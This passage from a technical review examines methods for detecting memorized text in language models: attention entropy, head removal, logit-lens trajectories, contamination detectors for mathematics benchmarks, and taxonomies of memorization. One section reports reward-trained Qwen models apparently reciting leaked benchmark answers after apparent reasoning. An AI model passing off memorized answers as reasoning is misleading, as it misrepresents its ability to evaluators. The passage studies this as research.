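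Short-circuiting an early layer usually made the model incoherent. Short-circuiting one in the last quarter often sharply reduced exact recitation with little effect on standard benchmarks. Short-circuiting one layer had less effect in larger models, but short-circuiting a quarter of the layers at once brought exact recitation close to zero in every model. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the later layers is chiefly responsible for memorization. Their results support the narrower claim that recitation is more fragile than other abilities when later attention is missing. Early attention may matter just as much for recitation, but removing it usually destroys the model's other abilities too. An exact-match test also counts a recitation as stopped after a single wrong token.

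The intervention also shows why concentrated attention and recitation need not go together. A short-circuited head puts all its weight on one token, so its attention entropy is 0, the lowest possible value, yet the model recites less. Recitation depends on which tokens the heads attend to, which entropy does not measure.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed individual heads instead of whole layers. To find heads that the model did not need for predicting Wikipedia text, they trained an on-off switch for each head while keeping the rest of the model fixed. With 32-token prompts, removing 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads cut the number of sequences it recited from 5,540 to 473 and improved its perplexity on other Wikipedia text from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing the same number at random left only 330 recitations but raised perplexity to 146.8, so damaging the model indiscriminately also reduces recitation.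 The Pythia-2.8B results are better evidence that the choice of heads matters. Removing the selected heads reduced recitations from 20,000 to 2,875 and slightly improved perplexity, while random removal left 4,326 recitations and more than doubled perplexity.

Removing heads also shrank the entropy difference between memorized and other text by about two-thirds in Pythia-2.8B and reversed it in GPT-2 XL. Average entropy in GPT-2 XL became higher on the memorized sequences (3.53 against 3.43), although saturation was still more common on them. A developer who prunes a model would therefore have to recalibrate an entropy-based detector, and might have to reverse its direction.

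A detector trained on one kind of text may rely on the wrong attention heads for another. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) replaced the output of one head at a time with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measured how much of a memorized continuation changed. They then compared the most important fifth of the heads for different texts, measuring overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two random sets would overlap by about 11%.

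| Model | Two texts from one domain | Two different domains | Heads important in every domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 68% | 15% | 0.00% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 88% | 19% | 0.38% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 97% | 22% | 1.37% |

The overlap between domains is only slightly above chance. Some of the agreement within domains could come from ties. If removing most heads leaves a continuation unchanged, many heads have the same score, and a fixed tie-breaking rule would select the same ones each time. Chen and colleagues also ranked heads only on memorized sequences, so the heads that matter for memorized code may matter for any code. Even so, a detector that learned from the entropies of particular heads on software licences could not rely on the same heads when the model recites a novel.

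Models can also memorize new text without adapting their attention heads to it. Huang and colleagues continued training Pythia-160M on data with new passages inserted, and in one version they updated only the MLPs. When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, this version memorized 40 tokens of it on average, about 80% as many as a version in which all weights could change. When a passage appeared once in every 50,000 examples, the MLP-only version could not memorize it. Attention still has to carry information between positions. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), small models whose attention weights stayed at zero throughout training failed to learn their training sequences.

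Attention patterns can still change when the heads' weights are frozen, because the queries and keys depend on hidden states that the retrained MLPs alter. Recitation could therefore still change attention entropy in such a model. But if heads trained only on other text can support most of a recitation, there is less reason to expect a distinctive attention pattern whenever a model recites.

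## How predictions form from layer to layer

Attention weights show where a head reads from, but not which word the model is about to produce. Other detectors use the logit lens to follow the prediction from layer to layer. If a model recalls memorized words but has to work out new ones, it might settle on the memorized ones earlier or more abruptly.

### Decoding a middle layer

The final hidden state equals the state after layer ℓ plus everything the remaining layers add:

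h(L) = h(ℓ) + Σ [a(k) + m(k)]

where L is the number of layers and the sum runs over k from ℓ + 1 to L. The logit lens leaves out the sum and decodes h(ℓ) as if it were the final state:

p(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ)))

where W is the output matrix and norm is the rescaling step that normally follows the last layer. At the last layer there is nothing left to omit, so the lens returns the model's actual output.

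Suppose the prompt is "crying over spilt" and the vocabulary contains only "milk", "wine" and "water". Their scores are 2, 1 and 1 after layer 10, and 6, 1 and 1 after layer 20.

| Measure | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "milk" | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Rank of "milk" (0 is the top) | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy of the three probabilities | 1.41 bits | 0.12 bits |

The *prediction depth* is the earliest layer from which the top token stays the same through the last layer. If "milk" becomes the top token at layer 10 and remains so, the prediction depth is 10, even if the prediction is still far from certain at that layer. A detector can compute the entropy at each layer as the model runs. It can trace the predicted token's rank and probability back through the layers only after the last layer has determined which token that is, but this is still before the token appears.

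The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that, in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some words over others, and its average distribution differed from that of the model's real output by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, Pythia 160M differs from the far larger Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits.

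One cause is that the omitted layers may add something other than zero on average. Another is that different layers may represent the same information along different directions. The *tuned lens* corrects for both with a learned matrix A and vector b for each layer:

TunedLens(h(ℓ)) = LogitLens(A(ℓ)h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

Training the tuned lens brings its decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution. This training uses no labels, so it doesn't teach the lens to recognize memorized texts. On one passage, Belrose and colleagues got sensible predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 with the tuned lens but not with the logit lens. A late jump in a logit-lens trajectory can therefore come from the lens instead of the model.

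Decoding every layer takes a lot of computation. In Llama-3-8B, the output matrix has about half a billion entries, so applying it after all 32 layers takes roughly twice as many multiplications as generating the token. Storage is less of a problem if only a summary of each distribution is kept. *TriLens* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations, decodes three states per layer and stores only the entropy of each distribution, which takes 96 numbers per token instead of 49 megabytes.

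*Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) calls such a list of entropies an *entropy profile*. Rising entropy generally means that the probability is spread over more tokens. In four Llama and Gemma models, layer-to-layer changes in entropy had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in the number of tokens that make up the top 60% of the probability.

### Memorized idioms

The search for memorization in these trajectories goes back to *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* by Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022). They wanted text that a model could complete only from memory, and chose idioms. "Crying over spilt" could sensibly end in "wine" or "juice", so a model that predicts "milk" has probably memorized the phrase. They dropped idioms of fewer than four words and those whose last word a model could guess from part of the phrase or from a related word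 in it, leaving 814.

Haviv and colleagues counted an idiom as memorized if the model predicted its last word, which GPT-2 medium did for 364 idioms. They compared these with the idioms the model got wrong and with Wikipedia snippets of similar length. In each case they tracked the token the model finally predicted, whether or not it was correct.

Predictions for memorized idioms formed in two phases. In GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, the average rank of the final word fell from about 3,000 to near zero by layer 20, while its probability stayed below 0.1. The probability then rose steeply to more than 0.6. In the other two groups, the phases were much less distinct, the predicted tokens started at a better rank (around 1,500), and the final probability was only about 0.2. Haviv and colleagues suggest that common word pairs promote ordinary predictions in the first layers, whereas an idiom's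 ending depends on the whole phrase.

Part of this contrast follows from how they formed the groups. A model is usually more confident when it is right, and a probability curve that ends at 0.6 has to rise further than one that ends at 0.2. The average rank also hides a lot of variation. When Haviv and colleagues sorted GPT-2 medium's memorized idioms into seven clusters, 55% fell into one where the final word already had a good rank at the start. The later rise in probability appeared in all seven clusters.

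They also trained classifiers to separate memorized idioms from missed ones in two GPT-2 and two BERT models. Using the probabilities from all layers, the classifiers were 78% to 85% accurate, only 0.7 to 6.5 percentage points better than with the last layer's probability alone. Using ranks alone, they were 60% to 73% accurate. Most of the useful information was therefore already in the output.

Haviv and colleagues tested what the layers do by removing feed-forward updates, the contributions that individual MLP neurons make to the residual stream. For 100 idioms that GPT-2 medium had memorized, they removed either the ten largest updates or all the others, in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. Removing all but the ten largest from the first layer changed every prediction. The effect shrank quickly over the first ten layers, and in the upper layers the predicted word rarely changed,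 although its probability fell by up to a third.

Haviv and colleagues conclude that early layers retrieve the memorized word and later layers increase the model's confidence in it. But they ran the removal test only on memorized idioms. Early MLPs may matter just as much for ordinary predictions, which they could have checked by running the same test on the Wikipedia snippets. *Guess or Recall?* finds that one kind of memorization relies instead on attention in the highest layers.

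The two phases appeared again for 786 facts that GPT-2 medium completed correctly, such as a person's native language, but here the probability dropped from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers. Haviv and colleagues attribute the drop to prompts with more than one acceptable answer. Of the 100 prompts they checked, 82 had several correct continuations among the top five tokens.

### The late surge

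Chen and colleagues applied the logit lens to sequences longer than the single last word of an idiom, comparing 20 models from six families. They gave each model 32 tokens of training text and called the sequence memorized if the model reproduced all of the next 32 tokens, and unmemorized if it got none of them right.

Probabilities rose slowly in the early layers and sharply in the later ones for both memorized and non-memorized sequences, so a sharp late rise alone is not a sign of memorization. Memorized tokens still had higher probabilities in the later layers, often by more than 0.5, and became highly predictable well before the final layer. The size of this gap is partly due to the choice of groups, which leaves out every sequence that a model got partly right.

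The surge also occurs in tasks unrelated to recitation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a 28-layer model instructed not to produce a particular word. The word's probability stays near zero up to layer 21 and then rises sharply. It keeps rising to the final layer when the model produces the word anyway, but peaks around layer 25 and then falls when the model follows the instruction.

Chen and colleagues also added random noise to the residual stream at the first layer and compared the attention heads with those of the undisturbed model. Similarity fell in the early layers and rose again in later ones, but it recovered less on memorized sequences. Chen and colleagues suggest that early layers prepare the memorized content and later layers turn it into output probabilities, which fits Haviv and colleagues' account. However, noise added at the first layer would have disrupted the early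 layers wherever retrieval took place.

### Contaminated mathematics problems

A benchmark is contaminated when its test problems were in a model's training data. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogitTrace*, present a detector for contaminated mathematics problems, which they first released under the name MemLens. They give the model a problem followed by "Answer:" and decode every layer at the first position of the answer. They then keep only the digits:

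p_ℓ(d) = Σ p_ℓ(t) over tokens t for digit d / Σ p_ℓ(t) over tokens t for any digit

The rest of the vocabulary cancels out of this ratio, so a monitor could skip most of the logit lens computation and score only the digit tokens.

Each layer supplies ten digit probabilities, their maximum and entropy, and the change in each value since the previous layer, which makes 24 series of numbers. A small convolutional network moves short filters along the layers, so it can detect a pattern such as a sudden rise wherever it occurs. It then classifies the problem as contaminated or clean.

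The contaminated examples came from the AIME contests of 1983 to 2024 and from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. He and colleagues kept those where the model, given part of the problem, reproduced the rest exactly. The clean examples came from AIME 2025, Minerva Math and LiveMathBench. To test whether the detector depended on exact wording, they had GPT-4o mini rephrase the problems, make small edits, or translate them into French. The table gives the detector's AUROC.

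| Model | Original | Rephrased | Small edits | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.982 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.837 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.962 | 0.918 | 0.922 | 0.900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.925 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.905 | 0.960 | 0.949 | 0.927 |

On rephrased problems with Qwen2.5-7B, the detector caught 63% of the contaminated examples and flagged 2% of the clean ones. An exact-completion test caught 17% of the contaminated examples. In the same model, the detector caught only 20% of the contaminated French versions. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 1.5% to 14.8% across all models and versions. The detector did not always beat perplexity on the original wording. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, perplexity caught 96% of the contaminated problems, compared with 89% for the detector, and had fewer false alarms.

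He and colleagues find that contaminated examples tend to settle on a digit earlier, while clean ones build up a preference gradually. Some of this difference could arise because the two groups come from different benchmarks. AIME answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, whereas many Minerva Math answers are decimals or formulas. A detector that reads digit probabilities at the start of an answer may well respond to this difference in format. Rephrasing would not remove the cue, because GPT-4o mini was told to keep every number and formula. He and colleagues also describe the clean benchmarks as newer than the models, but Minerva Math dates from 2022.

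A second experiment compares the same problems before and after the model is trained on them, which avoids the difference between benchmarks. He et al. fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on clean problems for 32 passes using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The matrices' rank sets how much they can learn. The researchers kept the detector fixed.

| LoRA rank | Problems completed exactly | Problems flagged as contaminated |
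|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 14.9% |
| 64 | 58.9% | 38.0% |
| 512 | 78.5% | 45.1% |

The detector clearly responds to something that the fine-tuning changed. The first version of the paper called this causal evidence of memorization, while the current one claims only that the detector is sensitive to changes that exposure induces. The more cautious wording is right because the paper compares the fine-tuned model only with the original, not with a model fine-tuned to the same extent on other mathematics problems. Part of the effect could therefore come from training on this kind of text in general. In one example, the fine-tuned model's prediction settled early on an incorrect digit.

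The table also shows that the detector tracks recitation only loosely. At rank 512, it missed at least 40% of the problems that the model could complete word for word. Before any fine-tuning, the model completed 17.8% of the supposedly clean problems, so those problems would count as contaminated under the rule that He and colleagues used for their positive examples.

In the MemLens version, He and colleagues also tested how many of the model's layers the detector needs. Using only the first third of the layers, it had an F1 score of 69% on Qwen2.5-7B and 65% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 95% and 89% using all layers. If half of the examples were contaminated, flagging every example would give an F1 score of 67%, so the first third may carry little usable signal.

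### Leaked answers in Qwen models

A model can also state a leaked answer after pages of apparent reasoning. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in models trained by reinforcement learning, which normally rewards correct final answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves on some benchmarks even when the rewards are random or favour wrong answers. Yan and colleagues think such training makes the model retrieve answers it memorized when the benchmarks leaked into its training data.

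Yan and colleagues' main logit-lens example is a MATH-500 question whose answer is 4. They sampled one correct response and one that ended in 3. In the correct run, the MLP in layer 19 first promoted "4", its probability dipped at layers 21 and 22, and the MLP in layer 23 then promoted it strongly enough to remain the top prediction. In the wrong run, the MLPs in layers 23 to 25 still promoted "4", but the earlier signal was weaker and "3" ended up more probable. Two more questions for the same model showed the same peak, dip and rise, as did a correct answer from Qwen3-8B. In LLaMA-3.1-8B and OLMo 2 7B, which they use as controls because neither shows signs of having memorized the benchmark, the answer's probability stayed near zero until the last few layers.

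There are only a few cases, and the control models answered different questions, so other explanations remain possible. The trajectories may show the Qwen model copying a result from its own working, since before stating its final answer it had already written "−1 + 5 = 4" in the correct run and 3 as the output of a short program in the wrong run. But the control models also wrote out their results before the final answer, so copying alone wouldn't explain why only the Qwen models have the peak.

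A difference between model families might explain why the answer appears late in the LLaMA control. Ali and colleagues compared 12 models and found that entropy profiles cluster by family, not by size. GPT models start with high entropy and gradually narrow their predictions. Llama models start with low entropy, rise to a long high plateau and narrow their predictions only at the end, which fits the late answer. A Qwen model answering a question that had not leaked would be a closer control.

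Yan and colleagues have firmer evidence that the middle layers matter in Qwen2.5-Math. When they restored the original weights of the MLPs in layers 18 to 20, accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 questions that they class as leaked, but stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench, which they treat as free of leaks. However, the labels are questionable. Yan and colleagues class a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, yet the original model answered 78% of these questions correctly in this experiment. Many may be questions that the model gets right on some attempts. They also class Minerva Math as contaminated for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while He and colleagues use it as a source of clean examples for the same model.

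So far there is little reason to expect the peak, dip and rise outside the Qwen family. Even within the family, the evidence is mixed. When Yan and colleagues transplanted activations from the trained Qwen3-8B into the original version, the results resembled those for LLaMA and OLMo. Ali and colleagues found that profiles of different-sized models in one family line up once depth is rescaled, so a signature might carry over from a small Qwen model to a larger one. Part of the shape also occurs without leaked answers. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, for example, a forbidden word peaks and then falls.

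The Qwen examples are also limited to short numerical answers, whereas a recited speech has hundreds of tokens, each with its own trajectory. Huang and colleagues found that only some tokens of a memorized sequence depend on the prompt that triggered it, so the trajectories within a passage would probably vary in shape. Entropy profiles also differ between output formats such as poems, scientific writing and chat logs. A detector trained on short answers could report a change in memorization when only the format has changed.

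### Easy tokens also settle early

Tokens that are easy to predict without any memory of the text, such as the end of "giraffe", can also become the top prediction in an early layer and reach a high probability. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) reports that computer vision researchers introduced prediction depth as a measure of an example's difficulty. Belrose and colleagues likewise found that a model's predictions tend to settle in later layers for examples it takes longer to learn. An early prediction may therefore show only that the token was easy to predict.

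This could explain a result from MemLens. MemLens tested its detector on the mathematics questions in MMLU, a widely used benchmark, without labels showing which ones Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen. The detector flagged 94.9% of them, and the model's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher on those than on the rest. MemLens suggests that much of the model's success may come from recall, but the same gap would appear if the detector were flagging easy questions.

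Entropy at a single layer can also help predict whether an answer is correct. On four question-answering datasets, *TriLens* uses it to separate correct answers from hallucinated ones with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.86. For Qwen2.5-7B, layer 4 worked best on one dataset and layer 27 on two others. A recitation detector based on entropy could pick up the same differences in correctness, and the best layer for one kind of text might work poorly for another.

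It is less clear how strongly a prediction's ease affects the layer where it settles. Kim and colleagues used the tuned lens on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets, and treated wrong answers as uncertain. The chosen answer's probability jumped at about the same layers whether it was right or wrong. Wrong answers usually settled slightly later, but the correlation between being wrong and prediction depth never exceeded 0.48 and was mostly below 0.3. The presence of abrupt jumps under the tuned lens also suggests that they are not just a fault of the logit lens.

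If these results held for ordinary text, ease of prediction would explain only a small part of any difference in depth between memorized and novel text. But the model in these tests only had to choose a letter, and right and wrong answers may differ less in difficulty than a stock phrase and a surprising new sentence do. A more direct test would compare memorized and novel tokens to which the model gives similar final probabilities, say between 0.95 and 0.99. If the memorized tokens still settled at different layers than the novel ones, their trajectories would contain information that the output lacks.

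## How detection varies across kinds of memorization

A model might recite a software licence, the numbers from 181 to 202, and a paragraph that occurred twice in its training data. All three count as memorized under the exact-completion test, and most researchers have trained and tested detectors without separating them. If a model produces them in different ways, a detector that works well on licences could miss the paragraph, which may matter more than the licence if it contains someone's address.

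### Recite, reconstruct, recollect

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divided memorized text into three categories. They started from a public list of 64-token sequences in the Pile that the Pythia models complete exactly from the first 32 tokens, which makes them (64,32)-memorized. The rules apply in order:

1. If the last 32 tokens occur more than five times in the training data, the sequence belongs to the recite category.
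2. Otherwise, if the text follows a repeating or incrementing template, it belongs to the reconstruct category.
3. Anything left over belongs to the recollect category.

A program finds templates by cutting the text into pieces and looking for a cycle in which every position either stays the same or changes by a constant amount. "28-63, 28-64, 28-65" counts as a template because the 28 stays the same and the other number rises by one each time.

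| Category | Example from the Pile | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Recite | a Bible verse listing who "will not inherit the kingdom of God" | 175 |
| Reconstruct | the numbers from 181 to 202 | 2 |
| Recollect | Bible verses about entering "through the narrow door" | 4 |

Prashanth and colleagues found many legal and religious texts in the recollect category, which covers rare passages. They suspect that the model had memorized small differences between versions, such as translations of the same Bible verse.

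The cutoff of five copies is based on the model's outputs. Prashanth and colleagues compared the perplexity of memorized and unmemorized sequences at each number of copies. The two distributions differed most at six copies and were nearly identical for heavily duplicated text. The cutoff therefore marks where perplexity starts to predict memorization less well, and nobody had observed a change inside the model at that number of copies.

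In Pythia-12B, the recite category contains about 1.57 million sequences, the recollect category 250,000 and the reconstruct category 55,000. A detector tested on a random sample of these could miss every recollect sequence and still catch 87% of the sample. The recollect category, which covers rare text, also makes up a larger share of memorized sequences in larger models. Between the 70-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter models, the recollect category grew 13.5-fold, the recite category 4.3-fold and the reconstruct category 1.8-fold.

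Prashanth and colleagues then fitted a separate logistic regression for each category to predict which sequences a model would memorize. A predictable continuation made memorization more likely in every category. For rare text, extra copies also made memorization more likely, and rare words made it less likely. Beyond five copies, further duplication had little effect.

The effect of the prompt's predictability is less clear. In the detailed results, unpredictable prompts are associated with memorization in every category except reconstruct, perhaps because an unusual opening leads to only one continuation. But according to the paper's introduction, *predictable* prompts enable recitation of duplicated text. The separate regressions mostly predicted memorization better than a single regression for all text, but they had low precision on rare text.

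### Turning attention weights into images

These regressions describe the texts and the model's outputs, so they cannot show whether the model handles the categories differently. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier looked for such differences in attention weights. They reasoned that if two categories depend on different links between prompt and continuation, a small classifier given the weights should quickly learn to tell them apart. If it keeps confusing them, the boundary between the categories probably doesn't match a difference in attention.

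The model first reads all 64 tokens, and each head produces a 64-by-64 grid of weights A(t,i). Pythia-12B has 1,440 heads, so Dentan and colleagues reduced the input to one grid per layer, taking either the average or the largest weight across the layer's heads. With the largest weight, the grid for layer ℓ is

X(ℓ,t,i) = max over heads h of A(ℓ,h,t,i)

A convolutional network then treats the 36 grids as an image with 36 colour channels. It detects a pattern wherever it occurs, which suits attention weights because a repeated phrase produces a diagonal stripe whose position depends on where the phrase appears. After two layers of filters, two ordinary layers assign a category.

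For each taxonomy, Dentan and colleagues trained networks on 4,000 sequences per class and tested them on 2,000. They used three Pythia models (2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters) and eight network settings, and recorded results after each of three passes through the data. This produced 144,000 predictions per class, but from far fewer texts, because each text was scored many times. They kept training short so that a taxonomy would do well only if its classes were easy to tell apart.

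They ranked 54 taxonomies by the F1 score of the worst class, because an average could hide a class that the networks never learned. The taxonomy of Prashanth and colleagues scored 64.7%. The table shows the percentage of each true class that the networks assigned to each category.

| True class | Novel | Recite | Reconstruct | Recollect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 84.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 12.9 |
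| Recite | 1.9 | 76.9 | 4.3 | 16.9 |
| Reconstruct | 0.1 | 0.2 | 90.0 | 9.7 |
| Recollect | 6.2 | 9.5 | 17.6 | 66.7 |

Detection is weakest for the recollect category. The networks often mistook its sequences for templates, and most of the novel text they misclassified was labeled as recollect. In one example, a list of file paths in a build script falls into the recollect category because it occurs only five times and does not strictly repeat or count, but its attention weights have the diagonal stripes typical of a template.

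### Guess and recall

Dentan and colleagues recommend a simpler taxonomy that ignores the number of copies:

- *Non-memorized*: the model does not complete the sequence exactly.
- *Guess*: the model completes it, and either the text follows a template, as before, or the continuation resembles the prompt, with a ROUGE-L or ROUGE-3 score of at least 0.5. (ROUGE-3 measures how many three-word runs two texts share.)
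- *Recall*: the model completes it, and neither condition holds.

The worst class now had an F1 of 89.0%. Some texts also change category unexpectedly. A passage that runs "from the tribe of Simeon 12,000, from the tribe of Levi 12,000" has seven copies and belongs to the recite category, but it is so repetitive that it would almost certainly count as guessed.

Part of the improvement comes from having three classes instead of four, but the gap is still large (0.53 against 0.84) after rescaling the scores so that random guessing gets 0 and perfect classification gets 1. Most of this gap seems to come from merging the recite and recollect categories, and the new ROUGE conditions add little. In the full ranking in *Guess or Recall?*, a taxonomy that merged the two categories but kept the old template rule scored 87.7%, and its average F1 across classes was slightly higher than the recommended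 taxonomy's (90.7% against 89.9%).

"Guess" covers only continuations that resemble their own prompt, so text that is predictable for other reasons, such as the second half of a stock phrase, still counts as recalled.

To find where in the model the classes differ, Dentan and colleagues worked backwards through the trained networks. For each sequence, they estimated which cells of the grids could raise the score of the correct class, subtracted the average estimate for the other classes, and multiplied the result by the actual attention weights. They then averaged over all sequences in a class. In Pythia-12B:

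- Guessed text stood out in the lower layers, most of all in layer 6, where diagonal stripes link the continuation to similar text in the prompt.
- Recalled text stood out in layers 31 to 36, where each token attends to the few tokens just before it.
- Novel text stood out in the middle layers.

This could reconcile two earlier findings. Stoehr and colleagues linked memorization to an attention head in an early layer, while Menta and colleagues suppressed recitation by disabling attention in late layers. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the samples in Stoehr's dataset were code, which a model can often complete by following its syntax. The stripes also fit Slonski's observation that heads in early layers attend to earlier occurrences of the current token when text repeats.

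### Whether rare and duplicated text differ elsewhere in the model

Dentan and colleagues conclude that duplication makes memorization more likely without changing its nature, and that memorization after a few exposures may be an illusion. They even say that the attention weights of a random canary don't differ meaningfully from those of a licence with 1,000 copies. They planted no canaries, so that comparison is an extrapolation.

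The paper's own results show that attention weights differ somewhat between duplicated and rare text. When the networks labelled a recite or recollect sequence as one of those two categories, they chose the correct one 84% of the time. They may have been recognising the kind of text, since web boilerplate is more common among heavily duplicated sequences. The best four-class taxonomy in the ranking, at 72.8%, has a separate class for code, which also suggests that the networks respond to genre.

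Classifiers could also perform poorly on the recollect category because it mixes different kinds of sequences. Huang and colleagues found that most of the apparently rare sequences that Pythia-6.9B completed were templates or continued a pattern. A classifier could perform poorly on such a mixture even if the model had truly memorized some of the sequences from a few exposures and recalled them in a distinctive way.

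Kinds of memorized text could also differ in ways the networks' input doesn't capture. Pooling removes any record of which head produced a weight, so two kinds of text could rely on different heads in the same layer and look identical in the input. The input also leaves out the information heads move between tokens and everything the MLPs do. The MLPs are an obvious place to look for differences, because Huang and colleagues' models memorized some new passages when only their MLPs could change.

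Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, did find a difference outside the attention weights. They studied how training affects the model's loss on a memorized text x. The contribution of one training text z at one step is

I = −‖Φ(x)‖ · ‖u(z)‖ · cos(Φ(x), u(z))

where Φ(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged along the step, and u(z) is the part of the weight update that comes from z (the optimizer subtracts it from the weights). If the two vectors point in similar directions, the cosine is positive and training on z lowers the loss on x. If they point in opposite directions, training on z makes the model forget some of x.

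Eichin and colleagues sampled 32 sequences each from the recite and recollect categories, plus two control groups that the model had not memorized, and excluded code and repetitive text. In Pythia-1B, the cosine similarity between a text's own update and its gradient was 0.3 to 0.4 for recite sequences, about 0.25 for recollect sequences and about 0.18 for the controls. Updates from other training data worked against the recite sequences from step 256, mainly in the lowest layers, but had almost no net effect on the recollect sequences. The researchers infer that training keeps overwriting what the model has memorized of duplicated texts, so it must be trained on them repeatedly, while it retains rare texts because it stores them where other updates do little damage.

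This is evidence that duplication affects more than the chance of memorization. But the groups are small, and Eichin and colleagues had to simulate the updates without the optimizer's momentum. They also found the difference in training gradients, which a monitor doesn't compute. Two texts with very different training histories could still produce similar hidden states when the model recites them.

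Another of their experiments suggests a shared mechanism. When they set the weights of a single first-layer attention head in Pythia-1B to zero, the model could still complete only 5 of the recite sequences and 1 of the recollect sequences exactly. The loss on control texts rose by about 0.25, so the head also contributes to ordinary prediction. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

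That first-layer head is hard to reconcile with the claim that the lower layers are used mainly for guessed text, because Eichin and colleagues had excluded repetitive text and code. The methods may measure different things. Dentan and colleagues' method highlights attention patterns that differ between classes, so it would miss a head that is necessary for recitation but behaves the same way on all text.

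Both taxonomies also inherit errors from the public list of memorized sequences. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the completions they sampled from it, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. Some of the networks' apparent mistakes may be correct classifications of mislabeled sequences.

### What to expect from each detector

Only the convolutional networks have published results for every category. The other entries in this table combine results on particular texts with expectations about how each detector works.

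| Detector | Heavily duplicated text | Template text | Rare text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | Measured: detects famous texts and licences | Expected: low scores on counting, less certain on boilerplate | Not measured; may miss more |
| Attention entropy | Not measured separately | Expected: low entropy, whether or not the text is memorized | Not measured |
| Convolutional network on attention weights | Measured: 1.9% classified as novel | Measured: 0.1% classified as novel | Measured: 6.2% classified as novel |
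| Logit-lens trajectory | Measured on idioms: small gain over the final probability | Expected: predictions settle early, as for any easy token | Not measured |

The evidence that probes on hidden states detect memorization is strongest for duplicated text. Rupa and Andy reported leave-one-out results for GPT-2 Medium by type of content. Accuracy was 0.917 on legal text and 1.000 on code, web boilerplate and the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum", compared with about 0.5 when both classes were paraphrases. Each perfect score comes from a single memorized text, but the probe had no other example of that type to learn from, so its success isn't limited to licences. However, all of these texts are very common on the web, so the results are weak evidence about a paragraph with only two copies.

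Whether a probe flags counting and repetition as memorized depends on its training labels. Slonski included simple patterns among the non-memorized examples when choosing a labelling neuron, so those probes should mostly not flag a numbered list. A probe trained to treat every sequence the model completes exactly as memorized would flag it. Slonski's separate repetition probe might help with the guess class, much of which is inexact repetition, but no one has tested it on that class.

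Attention entropy will probably be least reliable for templates, which can concentrate attention even when the model has not memorized them. Recalled text may also have low entropy, because its tokens attend to their immediate neighbours in the last layers. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not split their memorized sequences by category, so the small average difference they found could come from templates or recalled text.

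Detection from logit-lens trajectories is least certain for recollect sequences, which appear rarely in the training data. He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on each mathematics problem 32 times, far more exposure than a recollect sequence gets, and the detector still missed more than half of the problems.

The convolutional networks did well on memorized text of every kind, but they classified 15.8% of novel sequences as memorized. The simpler taxonomy reduces this to 10.2%. A monitor that ignored guessed text and raised an alarm only for the recall class would detect 88.8% of recalled sequences and flag 4.2% of novel ones. If 0.5% of sequences were recalled and the rest were novel, fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct. The networks also classified each continuation only after it was complete, and the study did not compare them with a classifier given only the words or with an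 untrained copy of Pythia.

The gaps for rare text matter more if models often recite such text. Barmina and colleagues counted how often the first 50 tokens of each copied stretch occurred in the training data. When the open model Comma generated text without a prompt, 18% of its copies had a single match, 24% had two to nine, and 40% had at least a hundred. For DFM Decoder, a model built on Comma, 71% of the unprompted copies from one of its datasets had fewer than ten matches. Testing a detector only on famous texts would leave out a large part of this output.

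### Near-verbatim copies and paraphrases

All of these categories require an exact completion, but a model can also reproduce a passage with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact continuation of a sentence had a probability of 14.3%, which is all that an exact-match test would count. A version that differed by one token was slightly more likely, at 14.8%. The seven most probable versions were all within three edits of the original and had a combined probability of 52%.

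The way a labelling program compares a copy with the original also matters. One of the seven versions was only two edits from the original but differed from it at 22 positions, probably because an extra token shifted everything after it. A token-by-token comparison would label most of that copy as novel, and a detector trained on such labels would learn not to flag copies like it.

Probes on hidden states should tolerate small changes to memorized text, since Slonski's probe still recognised web templates that contained a new name. Both that probe and memTrace, the classifier for training texts, failed when the text was reworded more heavily.

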